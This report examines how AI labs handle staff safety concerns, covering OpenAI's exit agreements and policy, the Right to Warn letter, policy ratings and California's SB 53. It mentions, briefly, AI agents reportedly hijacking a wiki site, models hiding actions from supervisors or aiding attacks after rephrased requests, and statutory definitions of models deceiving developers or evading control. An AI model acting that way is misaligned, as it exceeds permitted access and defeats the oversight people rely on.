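# Internal reporting of safety concerns at AI labs and accountability for failing to act on them

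## What staff at AI labs can report, and who is expected to act

Internal reporting of safety concerns at AI labs means that an employee, manager or contractor tells the company about a danger or wrongdoing they have seen, whether through a manager, a compliance team, a hotline or the board. Accountability for failing to act covers what the recipients must do with a warning and what happens to them if they do nothing. The subject drew wide attention in May 2024, when the press reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had asked departing staff to give up the right to criticise it or risk losing their shares.

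Frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, matter most here. Laws that use the term define it by a threshold of computing power used in training. Outsiders see little of what happens inside these companies. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that most of what anyone knows about a developer's practices comes from its own disclosures. They cite a 2024 index of 14 developers in which the average score was 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about safeguards.

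Customers who query a finished model cannot see a test that a team skipped to meet a launch date, a worrying result left out of the summary for executives, or a test environment that a contractor mistakenly left connected to the internet. Even events outside the company can stay hidden. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and the public learned of it only from independent researchers (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

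Outside evaluators have gained some access to AI labs. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced "employee-like access" to its systems for staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, though it advised its own employees not to share model architectures (Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal). But a few outside evaluators cannot watch every team. The European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, makes a similar point about ordinary products, noting that people in the manufacturing and distribution chain are much closer to the evidence of unsafe goods. Addressing safety problems therefore depends heavily on the person who notices a problem and the person they tell.

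### Misconduct, model behaviour and contested decisions

Misconduct is a person breaking the law or company policy, such as an engineer bypassing an access control or a contractor copying restricted data to a private laptop. Because a rule exists, an investigator can establish whether somebody broke it.

Often no one is to blame for a model's dangerous behaviour. For example, a tester may find that a model hides its actions from the people supervising it, or that it will help plan an attack once the user rephrases the request. As with a defect report, the response depends on technical questions, such as whether others can reproduce the behaviour and how often it occurs, so the recipient needs expertise more than powers of investigation.

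Decisions are another matter. Somebody with the authority to do so shortens a test period, approves a launch over a tester's objection, or picks a design that makes a model harder to supervise. Three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, say they objected inside the company to new designs that could speed up capabilities while making the systems harder to understand or control. (OpenAI has since fired the three, it says for mishandling sensitive information and not for raising concerns. They dispute that.)

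Worries about model behaviour and about decisions are both AI safety concerns, meaning concerns that a model, product or decision could cause harm, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) distinguishes such concerns from misconduct in much the same way.

A contested decision is the hardest of these to report, because the reporter may have no violation to point to. The standard definition of whistleblowing, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), covers disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they consider an act legitimate when the organisation's members and society accept that it has the authority to do it. On their account, an employee who merely dislikes a legitimate act and suggests a better one is engaged in another form of dissent. But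 people often disagree about whether an act is legitimate. Near and Miceli noted that an act can look illegitimate to the reporter and perfectly correct to those in charge, because they apply different decision rules or one side has more information. Such honest disagreement is likely to be common at AI labs, because nobody has settled how much risk a developer may lawfully or decently impose on everyone else.

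A company can partly supply the missing standard by publishing a safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Staff can then report a release that skipped the framework's procedure as a breach of policy. Such a release may still break no law, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, and many existing whistleblower protections centre on lawbreaking. A well-informed engineer can also consider a release reckless even if it followed the framework fully.

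An engineer who reports a concern may be wrong. A tester may not know that another team has already fixed the flaw, and researchers disagree too often for a compliance office to investigate every lost argument. OpenAI tells its staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, provided that the decision was based on good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. This standard is reasonable but limited, because the people best placed to vouch for the quality of the debate are often those who made the decision.

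### From noticing to feedback

A warning passes through six steps and can fail at any of them. Someone notices a problem and reports it. The recipient sorts the report (triage), a person with authority decides what to do, someone carries out the decision, and the reporter hears back.

Staff need both access and judgement to notice a safety problem. Near and Miceli argued that observers are more likely to consider an activity wrongful when the evidence is unambiguous and the activity conflicts with their own values or the organisation's stated ones. A single odd transcript from a model is seldom unambiguous evidence.

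Many people who notice a problem don't report it. IZA World of Labor, a research digest on employment, lists several reasons, including fear of the consequences, not knowing the procedure and expecting that no action will follow. That last reason may matter more than it seems. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees cited by Near and Miceli, about 80% of respondents included effectiveness in the top two factors that would encourage them to report, while about 40% included protection from retaliation. Retaliation is any adverse treatment of a person for reporting or helping someone else report.

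Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied 868 cases from a British advice line for whistleblowers. People generally tried two or even three times inside the organisation before they went outside, if they went outside at all, and they tended to choose a more independent recipient each time. The figures probably overstate how long ordinary concerns go unresolved, because people whose manager fixed the problem at once have little reason to call an advice line.

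Triage can fail because nobody recognises a report as a report. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service in which 52.3% first raised their concern informally with a line manager, and only 7.3% first raised it with a line manager in writing. They also draw on interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers, many of whom became whistleblowers almost by accident. They mentioned a problem to their manager, then to senior management, each time assuming that the recipient would fix it. At a lab, an engineer who posts a worry in a project chat may believe that she has reported it, while her manager remembers only a discussion, so no one opens a file or is later responsible for ignoring the concern.

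The person who decides how to act on a report may lack the authority to stop anything, or may be involved in the problem. In a study of 33 legal cases that Vandekerckhove and Phillips review, employees who reported internally usually failed to stop the wrongdoing, partly because most had gone to managers who were involved in it.

In *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a failure at this step. He said he was told that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with an unreleased OpenAI model in India in 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. When the board found out, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft denied this and said that the Indian tests used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved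 the first release based on GPT-4. Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, and outsiders cannot tell which version is correct.

Kokotajlo also said that in 2023 he told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but nothing much changed.

Without feedback, someone who reports a concern cannot tell whether the company fixed the problem, considered and rejected the warning, or lost it. Some then report again, some go outside the company, and some give up. In a Norwegian study of public-sector workers, also reviewed by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 36% had to repeat a report because the people who could act had offered no improvement, explanation or clarification. A case in which the worker received only an explanation would not count toward that 36%.

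Supervisory inaction occurs when someone with authority fails to respond reasonably to a sign of danger or wrongdoing that they knew of or should have noticed. A manager who examines a warning, seeks advice and rejects the warning for stated reasons has responded, even if the decision turns out to be wrong.

### Rights to report and duties to act

A right to report lets people speak without punishment, while a duty to report, set by contract or by law, exposes them to consequences if they keep quiet. Near and Miceli pointed out that companies and agencies officially require internal auditors to report certain wrongs, even while colleagues press them to stay silent. Most engineers do not have a role that carries this duty.

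A duty to act on a report falls on whoever receives it. Under the European Union's directive, for example, workers may use an internal channel to report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety and network security. Companies with 50 or more workers must provide that channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up diligently, and give feedback within three months. The duty is limited because it rests on the company, not on a particular manager, and because "follow-up" includes assessing the allegation and then closing the procedure.

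A duty on staff to report concerns achieves little unless managers must also act on them, because an employee can satisfy the rule by forwarding a message that nobody answers. Managers' duty to act is also weak if staff need not report, since a manager can claim not to have known about the concern. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff to raise concerns but expects managers to escalate them promptly, which puts more of the responsibility on managers.

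Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. External reporting means telling someone outside the company, such as a regulator, legislator, expert or journalist. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making, and many external reports do not qualify. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI whom Nolan quotes, says existing law protects Californian whistleblowers from dismissal when they report to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they go to private third parties or the press.

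### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Its terms, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes from her article, barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said this put about $1.7 million at risk, most of what he owned.

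Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo then reported that documents leaked to Vox showed he and other senior executives had signed papers with such terms. On 23 May the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units and released most of those staff from the non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

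On 4 June thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously. They argued that while governments lack effective oversight of AI companies, insiders are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Confidentiality agreements nevertheless left them free to complain only to the companies that might be at fault, and ordinary whistleblower law did not help, since it deals with illegal acts and much of the risk was not yet subject to regulation. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

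1. To make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
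4. Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first.

William Saunders, one of the signatories, explained what information each request covers in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. The request about criticism covers opinions and public information. The open-culture request also covers confidential material, except trade secrets. Reports through the anonymous channel and last-resort disclosures could include any confidential information relevant to a concern. In his example, a company promises to answer concerns within 30 days. An employee who has heard nothing by then could go to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. An employee who ignored a working process and posted intellectual property online would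 have no claim to protection.

OpenAI answered that its staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* contrasts the letter with the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that people with major fears about rapid AI progress have a "misplaced sense of urgency". The letter's four requests all concern the freedom to speak, and none would oblige a company to act on the concerns it hears. Neither side dwelt on this gap.

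AI labs have been slow to publish their rules for reporting concerns. OpenAI released its internal policy in October 2024, becoming the first frontier company to do so, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy, Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its safety framework by January 2026, when OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published a policy, according to AIWI.

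California passed SB 53 in 2025, the first US state law with whistleblower protections specific to AI. Its protections extend to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, had not passed by January 2026.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Company policies show what a developer has promised and to whom, but not whether managers kept the promise. Statutes show what a court or regulator could enforce and against whom, which may be the company rather than the supervisor who failed to act on a warning. Enforcement in older industries shows what happens when authorities pursue individuals. Some of those industries also have non-punitive reporting, which protects people who report honest mistakes and reserves punishment for recklessness or concealment. But their inspectors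 usually work with settled technical standards, and AI has few.

Case reports from AI companies can show the exact step at which a warning failed, but they are a skewed sample. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six with named whistleblowers and sixteen anonymous. In all six named cases, the person tried internal channels first, went outside later, and saw some change at the company. These cases are weak evidence of what usually happens to a concern, because one that a manager quietly fixed or buried would rarely become a public case. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side. When someone who raised a concern loses their job, the employer commonly gives a reason other than the report, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether that reason is genuine or a pretext.

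Theory can explain why sensible people stay silent or fail to act on a report, and it predicts which rules might change that. Experiments can test such a prediction by varying one rule at a time, but their stakes are small and the relationships between participants are short. Reporting records and surveys cover far more people, but the number of reports a hotline receives each year rises both when wrongdoing spreads and when staff begin to trust the hotline.

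## What the labs' own policies require of staff and managers

AIWI considers OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has made public. It applies to employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. It has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns, which differ in almost every way that matters to the person reporting.

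### OpenAI's two procedures

When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI opens an investigation with target dates. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. OpenAI updates the person who made the report within 30 days of receiving it, unless there are "extenuating circumstances". In some cases, including those about harassment or retaliation, it may contact that person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

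At OpenAI, managers have a say in the outcome of an investigation. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then takes them to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". OpenAI does not explain who that manager is when the report concerns someone near the top of the company, although it may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations.

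OpenAI prefers that staff settle AI safety concerns in ordinary working discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who feels uncomfortable doing that, or thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance at any time or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning the reporter's identity. Compliance then reviews the concern with people who know the subject. It may conclude that the right people have already made the decision or are making it. Otherwise, it can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

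OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Its goal is to find out whether "the right decision makers" are acting on "sufficient information", a narrower question than whether the decision is safe. If a team told executives that a safeguard fails one time in ten and they released the model anyway, Compliance could close the concern because the right people had the facts. This approach has some merit, since a compliance officer is no better placed than the executives to judge how much risk is acceptable. It would also catch a worrying test result that somebody left out of a summary. But it offers little to an engineer who thinks that well-informed people are taking a reckless risk.

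The two-day and 30-day targets apply only to the misconduct procedure. OpenAI promises to tell someone who reports a safety concern anonymously when the review has ended, but sets no deadline. AIWI listed the new timelines among the main improvements on the company's 2024 policy, but did not mention that they exclude safety concerns.

A breach of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, could fall under either procedure. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the framework as an example of an AI safety concern. Its examples of misconduct include violations of company policies on AI safety, but only intentional ones. A team that forgot a required test would therefore probably face a review with no deadline, while a team that skipped the test on purpose would face an investigation. The person who reports the missing test will often not know whether the team skipped it on purpose.

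### What "asked" and "expected" amount to

OpenAI's wording of its employees' duties is soft and slightly inconsistent. On possible misconduct, it writes, "We ask you to raise it," and on the next page, "We expect you to tell us about conduct that might violate those policies." It asks, but does not say it expects, employees to raise AI safety concerns, and only when discussion and collaboration have not addressed the problem. It expects managers to escalate concerns promptly but does not define "promptly."

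OpenAI's policy expects managers to act on reports, but it sets no penalty for managers who fail to do so or for employees who stay silent. In the handling of reports, OpenAI explicitly threatens discipline, up to dismissal, only for retaliation, such as demoting an engineer for speaking up.

OpenAI could probably punish the manager anyway. Its definition of misconduct includes any violation of company policy, and the *Raising Concerns Policy* is a company policy. American technology companies also generally employ people at will, as AIWI points out, so management has wide discretion over whom to dismiss. But a manager who reads the policy has no particular reason to think he will be punished for failing to act, and the engineer cannot point to a rule that the manager plainly broke.

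There are decent reasons to be lenient with staff. A strict duty to report would put them in breach for misjudging an ambiguous transcript, and it might overwhelm Compliance with reports filed only for self-protection. These reasons apply less to managers, who have already received the warning and need only pass it on.

OpenAI imposes much firmer duties on outside firms. Under OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), updated on 15 October, a supplier must notify OpenAI in writing within 48 hours of becoming aware of an actual or suspected security incident. It must also investigate every concern its workers report, promptly and impartially. Under the anti-corruption clause, it must promptly tell OpenAI about suspected misconduct connected with its work. Some of the difference comes from the type of document, since a supplier code sets minimum terms for a commercial relationship and a staff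 policy is meant to encourage nervous people to speak up. Still, OpenAI has not given its own managers a duty to escalate concerns by a deadline, though the supplier code shows that it can write one.

### A contractor's test with live internet access

Suppose an OpenAI engineer notices a contractor testing a model's hacking skills in an environment that should be sealed off but has a working internet connection. She does not know whether the contractor opened the connection, failed to notice it or had permission to use it.

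OpenAI's policy covers misconduct by suppliers and partners as well as employees, and OpenAI tells staff who are unsure whether something counts as misconduct to report it anyway. The engineer can go to her manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the company's security investigators or the Integrity Line. If the contractor bypassed an access control, which OpenAI lists as an example of misconduct, the case goes to an investigator. If someone authorized to approve the connection did so, the engineer is disputing a decision, and her report will probably go to the safety review.

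The more urgent problem is that an acknowledgement can take up to two business days, which is quick for a complaint about expenses but far too slow for a test that is still running. The policy has no faster route for ongoing dangers, and it does not give the engineer authority to stop the test. OpenAI may well cover emergencies in its security procedures, and she would be sensible to call the security team at once, but she would not learn that from the policy on raising concerns.

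Now suppose she tells only her manager, who assumes the contractor's firm has already closed the connection. OpenAI expected him to escalate the matter, but Compliance never hears about it, so nobody acknowledges or tracks the report. She can go to Compliance herself, but she won't know she needs to unless she finds out that he did nothing.

The reporting route changes again if another contractor notices the lapse. In a footnote to the policy, OpenAI tells members of its "extended workforce" to report to their own employer first if the concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". The contractor must decide whether a live connection is an emergency, a term OpenAI leaves undefined, and whether any OpenAI employee was involved, which she may be unable to find out. If she reports to her employer, the firm that may have caused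 the lapse decides how to describe it to OpenAI, and the firm presumably wants to keep OpenAI's business.

OpenAI's supplier code gives her more freedom to report concerns. Suppliers may not prevent or discourage anyone from reporting directly to OpenAI or to a government authority. The code also opens the Integrity Line to concerns about OpenAI-related work and prohibits retaliation for good-faith reports. Suppliers must make reporting channels available to temporary, agency and subcontracted workers too. Firms that supply people to evaluate or attack models must let those workers pause, decline or escalate tasks outside the agreed terms without losing pay they are legally owed. If the live connection counts as a security incident, the 48-hour limit applies to the firm as well.

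Together, the documents allow a contractor to go straight to OpenAI, although OpenAI asks her to try her employer first in routine cases. A contractor who has seen only the footnote could easily think she can't report to OpenAI directly. The footnote is also attached to a sentence about misconduct, and the policy has no matching instruction for AI safety concerns. A contractor can therefore apparently go to OpenAI's Compliance team at once if she reports the live connection as a safety concern, but should start with her employer if she reports it as a colleague's misconduct.

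### What the other developers have published

Anthropic gives its employees three ways to report AI safety concerns, according to the voluntary-commitments page that Anthropic (2026) last updated in July:

- an emergency alerting and response system, for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services;
- a general forum for sharing concerns and suggesting safety improvements;
- an anonymous channel for reporting potential violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework.

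The engineer in the example would want an emergency system, but Anthropic describes its own as a response to harmful use of its services, which may not cover a badly sealed test. The anonymous channel is also narrow. Anthropic published its rules for reporting breaches of the framework in December 2025, and AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the policy as partial in its title. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concentrates on catastrophic risks, and the company says it handles other concerns elsewhere, for example through its usage policy. An employee worried about a serious but less than catastrophic harm would have to rely on the general forum, or on company rules that the December document does not cover.

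The best public account of the policies at Google, Meta and xAI is the one the Future of Life Institute compiled in November 2025. Google's code of conduct gave employees and its extended workforce reporting channels and a promise of no retaliation. Meta's code described reporting channels, explained how the company investigates reports and banned retaliation. It also referred to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the institute could not find publicly available. xAI said its employees had protections for telling government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", a phrase that would not obviously cover a skipped test or a weak safeguard.

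It is much harder to establish whether any of these companies disciplines managers who ignore reports. The institute's summaries of the Google and Meta codes cover channels, investigations and retaliation, but include no penalty for inaction. The 29 criteria that the institute uses to score whistleblowing policies do not include a manager's duty to pass on a warning, so dismissing managers who bury reports would not improve a company's rating. The institute's index does not cover Microsoft.

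Some of this secrecy is deliberate. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI began asking AI companies in 2025 to publish their whistleblowing policies. The same article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That argument concerns what employees might disclose and hardly applies to the policies themselves, which consist of procedures and guarantees, as AIWI argued in its campaign post *Call on AI Companies*.

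### How outsiders have rated the policies

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies from 0 to 10 on each of the 29 criteria, which it sorted into five groups. DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero throughout. The other six had these averages:

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
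| Reporting channels, access and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The three leading companies scored well on ways to report and on promises not to punish people who do, but badly on everything that happens after a report arrives. No company earned any points for acknowledging reports within seven days, letting reporters appeal against an outcome, or training its managers and investigators. None protected the people who receive and investigate reports, which matters to middle managers who have to pass bad news to their superiors. OpenAI and Google scored 5 on whether their investigators had enough independence, resources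 and expertise in AI safety, and every other company scored 0.

The companies differ most on the AI safety criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored 10 for protecting staff who report a breach of the company's safety framework, while Meta and xAI scored 0. Anthropic and Google each scored 8, and OpenAI 0, for protecting reports that the company had deceived outside evaluators, regulators or the public, or had suppressed safety results. OpenAI also scored 3 for the range of people it protects, while Anthropic and Google scored 10 because they cover people beyond current employees, such as contractors and suppliers.

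Google scored highest with a policy that outsiders cannot read, because the Future of Life Institute also counted what companies said about themselves in a survey. In the survey answers published in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), for example, four companies said that they protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. Outsiders can check such an answer only if the company has published its policy. The zeros are also uncertain, because Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions and the institute found no public policy from DeepSeek. Their scores show a lack of information more than a proven lack of channels.

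Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic scored 0 for making its policy accessible, but published part of the policy the following month. OpenAI scored 0 for acknowledgement and feedback before its 2026 policy, which would presumably raise both scores, at least for misconduct. OpenAI may also check for retaliation after 30 to 45 days, but this would still fall well short of the twelve months of monitoring the institute looks for.

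The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and grades from a panel of seven experts. For governance and accountability, the panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. Three of the four indicators behind this grade concern whistleblowing: how open the policy is, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and record. The fourth is company structure, so the grade reflects more than how a company treats internal reports.

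Meta's case shows why a rating should count a company's record as well as its written policy. The institute called the quality scores for Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said that Meta undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute also urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's policy names that group as one of the places where a safety concern may end up, so leadership could overrule the group even after an engineer had persuaded it. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

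*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Commitments about speaking up would most naturally fall under risk culture, one of six parts of the governance score; others include audit and board oversight. The median score for overall governance was 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, and the gap between that score and the median was wider than in any other area examined. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one explanation is that good governance practices already exist in other industries, whereas parts of AI risk analysis still have to be invented.

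Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described in any detail a role resembling an executive risk officer, scoring 75% on that criterion. Microsoft was one of three companies that scored 25% for mentioning something similar without details, and the median score was zero. Without such an officer, staff may have no obvious person to turn to when a product manager blocks a warning. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies qualify important actions, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Under OpenAI's policy on concerns, Compliance likewise escalates a safety concern to leadership or the board "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe what companies have written down, and that practice may be better or worse.

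### Whether to report inside the company first

OpenAI strongly encourages its staff to raise concerns through internal channels, so that it can understand problems early and deal with them thoughtfully. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, which it links to US national security. Its confidentiality agreements prohibit staff from revealing trade secrets except in protected disclosures.

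AIWI, which often criticises the companies, has itself made much of the case for internal reporting. *Call on AI Companies* argued that research and engineering depend on discussion, and that people will usually raise less clear-cut concerns inside the company first. When the internal system works, the company can fix a problem before it becomes a crisis. The post cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards for tips about financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally. Like the British advice-line cases, that figure mostly leaves out people whose employer fixed the problem at once.

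AIWI is more cautious in its advice to individual insiders. It tells them to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, even internally, and gives several reasons. Employees generally can't enforce a promise in a company policy in court unless the company explicitly says they can, and an employment contract can disclaim the promise. Company lawyers who handle a complaint must act in the company's interest. Someone who reports only internally may also have less legal protection than someone who goes to a regulator. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, goes further and advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general.

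AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky. A fair comparison would also need the number of people who used each route and did not face retaliation, which can't be determined from the cases alone.

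In interviews that AIWI describes in its campaign post, many employees of frontier companies did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One expected subtle, indirect consequences for using an official channel, more than outright dismissal. The interviewees were willing to talk to a whistleblower support group, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common such fears are. The fear is still reasonable, because OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating an employee for raising a concern but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which a manager could use as a pretext.

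OpenAI and AIWI differ less on this question than they seem to. OpenAI does not require anyone to report internally first. Its staff may go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company, and it promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. AIWI wants internal channels to work, and its advice about lawyers is meant for serious cases. They disagree more about outside experts and journalists, whom OpenAI does not include among the "outside authorities" that staff are always free to approach. Its policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and its appendix for the European Union recognises protection for public disclosure only in limited circumstances. This boundary became a pressing issue in October 2026. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues were now "left guessing where the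 line is" after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers.

Whether to report internally or see a lawyer first probably depends on whether the company would want to know about the problem. AIWI suggests that insiders ask how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the problem, and whether the report fits with the company's commercial aims. A sandbox left connected to the internet passes both tests, since almost nobody at the company wants it open, and waiting for a lawyer would prolong the danger. If an engineer later learns that executives knew about the connection and kept it to meet a launch date, she is accusing the people who control both the investigation and her job, so an hour with a lawyer beforehand seems worthwhile.

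An employee could more easily decide what to do about a safety concern if she knew what had come of earlier reports. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), which AIWI's co-leader wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that under voluntary self-policing a company shares only what it wants to. In 2025, AIWI had already asked developers to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and how many of the people who file them complain of retaliation. No major AI company published such figures at the time.

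## What the law protects and requires

Employees can enforce a statute in court, but rarely a company's own reporting policy. Most whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for certain kinds of reports. Some also require companies to run a reporting channel. Almost none require individual employees to report a danger or individual managers to act on it.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law places further duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI,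 and classed only OpenAI as large. The list has probably grown since then as companies have trained newer models.

The strongest protection goes to covered employees, the staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 defines these incidents as:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft of or tampering with them, that results in death, injury or property damage;
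- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list describes the employee's job. She can report before an incident occurs. She may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. Those rules require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or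 serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a safety concern to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, outside researchers or safety nonprofits. This matters for the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, because the company accused them of sharing information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

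The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows the danger or the violation. She is protected even if she is wrong, as long as a reasonable person with the same facts would have believed the same thing. The Institute for Law & AI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers and notes that California's general law already used it.

The harder requirement concerns what the employee must reasonably believe about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful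 human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is publicly available elsewhere.

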